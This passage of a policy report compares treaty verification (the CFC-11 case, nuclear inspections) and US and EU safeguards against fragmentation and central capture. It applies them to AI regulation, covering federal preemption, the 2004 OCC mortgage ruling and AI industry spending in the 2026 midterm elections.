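Scientists can detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere, without any government's permission. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which proved that somebody was cheating but not who. Using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers then traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back. Without those stations, the members would have been unable to tell who was to blame, like the governments in Bednar's model.

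### Nuclear weapons: inspections with gaps

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975, so the effort to limit their spread has done better than he expected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without these weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament.

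Making fuel for nuclear bombs takes large, unusual facilities, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure the material in them. At first they mostly checked sites that governments had declared, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then offered an agreement that lets inspectors look more widely, but countries can decline to sign it.

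Punishment is the weaker part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea left in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Sanctions have made North Korea poorer but haven't disarmed it. India never joined the treaty and has tested nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the US persuaded other suppliers to exempt it from the usual limits on nuclear trade.

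In June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US bombed Iranian enrichment sites nine days after that. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so other governments could see less of its programme.

### What would a breach of AI rules look like?

A data centre that can train a frontier model may use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find it. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A secret training run would be harder to prove than illegal CFC production, and inspectors would need access to the site or to records from the chips. Experts at the July discussion complained that outsiders see little of how developers manage risk internally beyond what the developers publish.

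Rules on released models are easier to check because any government can test a model that is on sale. Incident reports could help too, if governments count the same things as incidents. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. The US and China would need to do the same before they could use their new channel to tell who is hiding problems.

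The closest AI equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban is the US restriction on exports of advanced chips to China, which hinders Chinese developers. But a country could escape the Montreal ban by joining the treaty, whereas no safety promise would get China unrestricted access to the chips, because the US also limits exports to keep its technological lead. The restrictions therefore give China little incentive to cooperate on safety. To use them to enforce a safety agreement, the US would have to offer to relax some of them in exchange for compliance, and so give up part of its lead.

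The aviation approach needs less trust between the two powers. The EU, India or a group of smaller countries could refuse to admit models that lack an independent audit to an agreed standard, wherever the developer is based. American and Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to comply even if their governments signed no agreement. The US might respond with tariffs, so acting as a group would be safer than acting alone.

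Poorer countries might accept safety rules in return for something they want, as they did with the ozone fund. Their governments have told the UN they want help building AI capacity. Many members of Pax Silica want assurances of continued access to American models, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced ones in June. Washington and Beijing both have a lot to offer these countries, but neither seems to have made its offer conditional on accepting safety rules.

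## Which safeguards have prevented both fragmentation and central capture?

Countries have no common authority strong enough to take over their AI rules, so the evidence on safeguards against both fragmentation and central capture comes mainly from the United States and the EU. No safeguard there has prevented both permanently, but a few have done so for decades, and how they failed helps in judging the AI bills now before Congress.

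### Floors and waivers

A federal floor preserves states' authority to set stricter rules while stopping them from competing for business by dropping below the minimum. It does little to keep those stricter rules consistent with one another. The federal minimum wage has been a floor since 1938, and about thirty states now require more. This causes little trouble, because an employer can pay one wage in Ohio and another in Texas. Securities regulation moved away from a federal floor in 1996, probably because one strict state could affect the price of a share offering everywhere. Floors seem to last where companies can treat states differently at little cost.

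The waiver for California's car standards did better at preventing both fragmentation and central capture, because it let states set stricter rules than the federal government but allowed only two sets of standards. But this is a single case, and it depended on federal consent, which Congress began to withdraw in 2025. It also needed one state with a head start, a large market and expert regulators, but for frontier AI, California, New York and Illinois could each claim to be that state.

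### Sharing out the enforcement

In 1970, Congress gave states a choice over workplace safety much like the one they already had over radioactive materials. A state may run its own programme if it is at least as effective as the federal one, and more than twenty do. Other states can leave the work to federal inspectors. This arrangement protects state authority, and the federal minimum limits fragmentation.

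The weak point of delegated enforcement is that local regulators may neglect it. In 1991, a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 people, many of them trapped behind locked doors. North Carolina ran its own workplace safety programme, and its inspectors had not visited the plant in eleven years. After the fire, federal officials took over part of the enforcement while the state hired more inspectors. The central regulator's power to take back enforcement can help prevent such disasters only if somebody checks the local regulator's work beforehand.

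The federal government and state attorneys general can also enforce the same rule. Under the 1998 federal law on children's online privacy, either can sue. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general brought a joint case against Google over YouTube, and the company paid $170 million. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act followed this model, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office said that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from being a "single point of failure". The draft would also have let state attorneys general request the confidential information that developers gave to federal officials. Without it, they would struggle to bring a case.

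Shared enforcement guards against a lax central regulator, and a single standard prevents most conflicts. The evidence covers several laws, mostly in consumer protection. But shared enforcement does not protect the states' power to write rules, so it is only a partial defence against a federal takeover.

### Model laws

States can agree on a common text without Congress. The best example outside insurance is the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales, loans and other business dealings. Lawyers whom the states appoint to a joint commission drafted it with a private legal institute, and by the late 1960s every state except Louisiana had adopted it. (Louisiana later took most of it.)

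Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the same commission's 1999 model law on software contracts, which consumer groups and many state attorneys general thought favoured software companies. A few other states passed laws to shield their residents from it. So an industry may find it easier to influence the people who draft a model law than all the legislatures that decide whether to adopt it.

Model laws have helped hold off a federal takeover in commercial law and insurance. They are less reliable against fragmentation, because any state can reject or change the text, and the insurance commissioners needed pressure from Congress.

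### Expiry dates

Trahan's office argued that the June draft's three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to stay engaged with the subject. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, prefers a limit of about two years. ChatGPT was not yet publicly available three years before that article appeared.

But expiry dates have a poor record of ending preemption. The temporary ban on internet access taxes became permanent. In 1996, Congress barred states from regulating several aspects of credit reports until January 2004, and a month before the deadline it made that ban permanent too. Two cases prove little, but in both, the companies that benefited had good reason to organize for renewal, while few people campaign for state laws that don't exist yet.

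### Votes and judges

Giving jurisdictions a vote in central decisions has mainly helped to prevent central takeovers. State officials' opposition helped to defeat the AI moratorium in the US Senate. A vote can also correct a jurisdiction that shirks, as when national privacy regulators in the EU used their votes to raise the fines that Ireland proposed. This safeguard fails when jurisdictions willingly hand over authority, as EU ministers did with the AI omnibus, or when a few of them can block repairs to a rule that works badly.

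An independent umpire is the only one of these safeguards that can directly stop either level of government from exceeding its powers. Courts have done this in the United States, Canada and the EU, but their ability to do so depends on politics. In 2005 Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the end of direct elections for governors, although it had taken the opposite view in 1996.

Even independent courts may give little guidance on a new subject for years. Jung notes that a federal court blocked Colorado's 2024 AI act in April 2026, but the state's attorney general had agreed to pause enforcement three days earlier, and the legislature replaced the act before any court made a final ruling.

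### Are several regulators harder to capture than one?

These devices all concern which government holds power. People have long disagreed about whether dividing power also makes it harder for an interest group to gain control.

Several regulators can be harder to capture than one. Suppose an industry has a 20% chance of capturing any one regulator, independent of the others. If it needs approval from three, it must capture all of them, and the chance falls to 0.8%. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that separate regulators are also harder to corrupt when each knows only part of what a company is doing, because none of them can offer it much in a corrupt deal. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, similarly argues that having many jurisdictions makes AI regulation more resilient.

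Madison argued in *Federalist* 10 that a smaller society has fewer competing interests, so one of them can dominate it more easily. Modern research gives this some support. George Stigler's 1971 article, which started the economic theory of capture, found that in the 1930s states tended to set tighter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed more directly with railways. Filipe Campante and Quoc-Anh Do found in 2014 that US states with isolated capital cities have more corruption, and that newspapers in those states cover state politics less.

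Even if each state is easier to capture than Washington, capturing all three may be less likely. At 50% per state, the chance of capturing all three is 12.5%, below the 20% for Washington. It passes 20% only when each state's chance is above about 58%. These figures assume that each state's capture is independent, and that assumption matters more than the chance per state. If one donor pays for campaigns in all three states, they may all be captured together. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee compared local and national capture in a 2000 model and found no general rule about which is more likely. The result depended on how well informed voters are, how well organized interest groups are, and how competitive elections are at each level.

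Having several regulators does not protect against capture if a company can choose among them, because it then needs to capture only one. If each of three regulators independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is about 49%. American banks have this choice because they can operate under a state or a national charter.

### The mortgage ruling of 2004

Mortgages provide the best test of what happens when a federal regulator displaces state protections. A 1994 federal law restricted the terms of very expensive home loans, but lenders made almost no loans above its thresholds. North Carolina passed a broader law in 1999, and by the end of 2007 about twenty states had laws that went further than the federal one. These laws restricted practices such as penalties for repaying early and lending without checking whether the borrower could repay. Eight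 other states had only copied the federal law, several of them to stop their cities from going further.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates national banks and is funded by the fees they pay. In February 2004, without a vote in Congress, it exempted these banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws. The OCC still had guidelines and examined banks, but it had no binding rule as strict as the state laws.

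Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, tested whether the exemption led to worse loans. They matched about 1.1 million mortgages from 2002 to 2006, which lenders had sold on to investors, with a federal database that shows who regulated each lender. Of these borrowers, 23% fell at least 90 days behind on payments between December 2006 and December 2008.

The OCC's ruling exempted national banks, while independent mortgage companies still had to obey state law. If the exemption did harm, national banks' loans should have worsened more than the independent companies' loans after 2004 in states with strong laws. Ding and colleagues controlled for borrowers' credit scores and debts, house prices and unemployment.

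The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinancing loans, where homeowners replace one mortgage with another:

1. Before the ruling, the odds of default on national banks' loans were 0.65 times as high in states with strong laws as in states without them.
2. After the ruling, they were 0.86 times as high, a rise of about 32%.
3. The independent companies' odds rose by roughly 10% against the same benchmark, which suggests that the market was getting worse anyway.
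4. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves a rise of about 20%, which Ding and colleagues attribute to preemption.

They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none on loans to buy a home. They attribute the lack of effect on purchase loans to state laws restricting those loans less, so the exemption changed less. But in the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the evidence was strongest for adjustable-rate refinancing. In both versions, they conclude that preemption raised the risk of default, but the 20% figure shouldn't be given much weight.

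The sample also leaves out loans that banks kept and any loan repaid or foreclosed on before December 2006.

*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) also supports the conclusion about the ruling's effect on lending. After the ruling, national banks in states that restricted risky loan features increased their lending with early-repayment penalties much more than national banks in other states did. Where national banks had a larger share of the market, their rivals responded with other risky features that state laws didn't restrict. The ruling may therefore have made the independent companies' loans worse too, in which case the comparison with them understates the harm.

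*A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) disputes that preemption contributed to the financial crisis. Some of the best evidence for this position comes from Ding and colleagues' own findings. The independent companies, which were subject to state law throughout, had higher default risk than national banks for every type of loan and in every period. So the states had authority over the riskier lenders and did not stop them.

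That is a fair point about the crisis as a whole, but it doesn't justify the ruling, because lenders could also escape state laws. JP Morgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the ruling, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. In the states with strong laws, the share of high-cost loans that those laws didn't cover rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. This shows that a federal agency can turn minimum standards into maximum ones without a vote in Congress. It doesn't prove that banks had captured the OCC, whose officials may have sincerely believed in uniform rules.

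Congress reversed part of the ruling in 2010, after the crisis. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cantero v. Bank of America, N. A.* (2024), the new law provides that federal law does not fill the whole field of national banking. Federal law can displace a state's consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. National banks' subsidiaries also lost their exemption.

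Courts have not settled what "significantly interferes" means. *Cantero* concerned a New York law that makes banks pay interest on money they hold for homeowners' taxes and insurance. The Supreme Court did not decide whether federal law overrides it and sent the case back to the appeals court. In 2026, that court ruled against New York, though two other appeals courts had upheld similar state laws, as the OCC acknowledged in a notice that RegAlert reposted. The OCC, which also displaced state laws in 2004, has now declared that federal law overrides New York's law and those of 13 other states and territories from 18 June (Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC finalizes rules confirming preemption of state mortgage interest on escrow laws*, 2026). It had issued no such rulings for more than a decade, according to Mondaq's *OCC preemption decision and final rule regarding mortgage escrow account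 state laws*.

### What AI money did in 2026

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the midterms, which offers some evidence of how much pressure an industry can put on each level of government. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

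The money came from both sides. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic is a major backer of its main opponent, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. By Gage's count, groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million.

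Election results are a poor measure of influence. CNBC reported that 25 of the first 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future won their primaries, but a group can get a record like that by choosing likely winners. In the general election, it lost all three competitive races it entered. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Spending on safe seats buys goodwill with people who will be in Congress anyway, and the value of that goodwill is not yet known.

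Gage also warns that the effect of money is hard to separate from the national swing, in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. According to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

The most expensive fight was about a state law, New York's RAISE Act. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote it, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Politicians with national ambitions are supposed to be a safeguard of federalism, but national donors can punish them for state laws when they seek national office. Still, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, so legislators elsewhere could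 conclude that writing such a law would either help or hurt their own campaigns.

The clearest numbers on state elections are from California. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to outside groups that spent on legislative races. Outside spending on those races had passed $128 million by the end of October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. This supports Madison's worry, since the donors included companies that the legislature regulates. But those donors also included Uber and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, whose own group took the pro-safety side in federal races. California's legislators are full-time and closely watched, so an industry could probably get further with much less money in a small state.

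Political funders can also lose enthusiasm. Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million midterm fund in October, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

Stricter rules can serve incumbents too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, points out that audits and pre-release tests could become a barrier to startups about to enter the frontier tier. Khan also warns that a federal body that keeps updating its own standards is constantly open to influence from the most technically capable companies it deals with. OpenAI's plan would have the body develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Public consultation on each change would help, but the plan does not provide for it.

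### Which devices does AI regulation have?

| Device | United States | European Union | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rules that let units go further | No, but several bills propose them | Partly: countries may be stricter on workers' rights and on police use of face recognition | Partly: the Council of Europe convention, once in force |
| Waiver for a leading unit that others may copy | No | No | Not applicable |
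| Enforcement handed to willing units | No | No: every country must enforce, willing or not | Not applicable: countries already do all the enforcing |
| Shared enforcement | No, but the June 2026 draft proposed it | Partly: the AI Office and national authorities mostly supervise different systems | No |
| Model laws | Partly: insurance has a model bulletin, and the frontier laws are near copies | Not needed, because there is a common text | Partly: the OECD's definition and principles |
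| Expiry dates | No, but the June 2026 draft proposed one | No, though the Commission must review the Act regularly | Partly: the UN panel's mandate lasts three years |
| Units' votes on common rules | Partly: in the Senate, but not in federal agencies | Yes | Yes, but the bodies make no binding rules |
| Independent umpire | Yes, but slow | Yes, but it relies on the Commission to bring cases against governments | No |

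The EU has the two safeguards that best protect member states from central capture, but it lacks a good remedy for countries that don't enforce the rules. In the United States, more safeguards are in proposed bills than in enacted law, so the details of those bills matter a lot.

### When should preemption start?

Khan's main warning about a federal framework is that preemption can take effect the day a president signs the bill, while the federal duties may take years to put in place because someone has to write the tests, define the terms and license the auditors. In the meantime, the state laws would be gone with nothing to replace them.

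Congress overrode Vermont's labeling rules for genetically modified food in 2016, but food companies did not have to follow the federal replacement until January 2022. AI rules could be just as slow. Khan notes that four years after Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, officials had still not decided which incidents count.

A delay like that would defeat the purpose of an expiry date. If preemption lasts three years from enactment and the federal rules take four, the ban on state laws would end before there was a federal rule to assess. Even if the rules took 18 months, Congress would have only 18 months of experience with them when it decided on renewal, or six months under a two-year limit. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute proposes keeping state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, which would avoid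 this problem if the three years also started then.

Bullock adds that Congress should preempt only what it regulates, so a federal law on whistleblowers and transparency should displace only state laws on those subjects. The June draft did not follow this principle in at least one place. Trahan's office explained that the draft would displace part of a California law that makes AI companies mark generated images, audio and video, and that a federal agency would write voluntary standards instead.

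### Who decides which law is more protective?

The three latest bills all propose a federal floor, which avoids the gap because stricter state laws stay in force while the federal rules take shape. A floor works well for publishing and reporting duties, since a developer can file an extra document in one state. It would work poorly for training requirements, for the same reason that the securities floor gave way. Congress could limit the variation among state laws, as the car standards do, by letting states exceed the floor only if they copy one approved alternative word for word.

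Under a federal floor, somebody also has to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, which can be hard when, for example, the two require audits of different risks.

Congress could leave the decision to the courts, but the banking cases suggest that judges may still disagree sixteen years later. Giving it to the federal agency that runs the programme would be quicker, but the OCC's record is a reason for caution. An agency that decides the limits of its own authority may favour itself or the companies it supervises, and the danger would be greater for an AI agency that depends on those companies for technical knowledge.

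The Clean Air Act handles this better by letting California determine whether its car standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. The federal agency can reject that judgment only if it is arbitrary. Under a similar AI law, a state could defend an audit rule that is weaker on one risk and stronger on another without showing that every clause is at least as protective as its federal counterpart. Federal health privacy rules instead list criteria for when a state law is "more stringent", which gives judges a definite test to apply.

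Some laws will be hard to compare under any test, so the bill should also say whether state or federal law prevails in doubtful cases. Jung reports that Anthropic wants courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the states' favour. Under that rule, companies would sometimes have to meet a state duty that adds little to the federal one. The opposite rule would sometimes remove a protection that has no federal equivalent, and the state could not restore it without another act of Congress.
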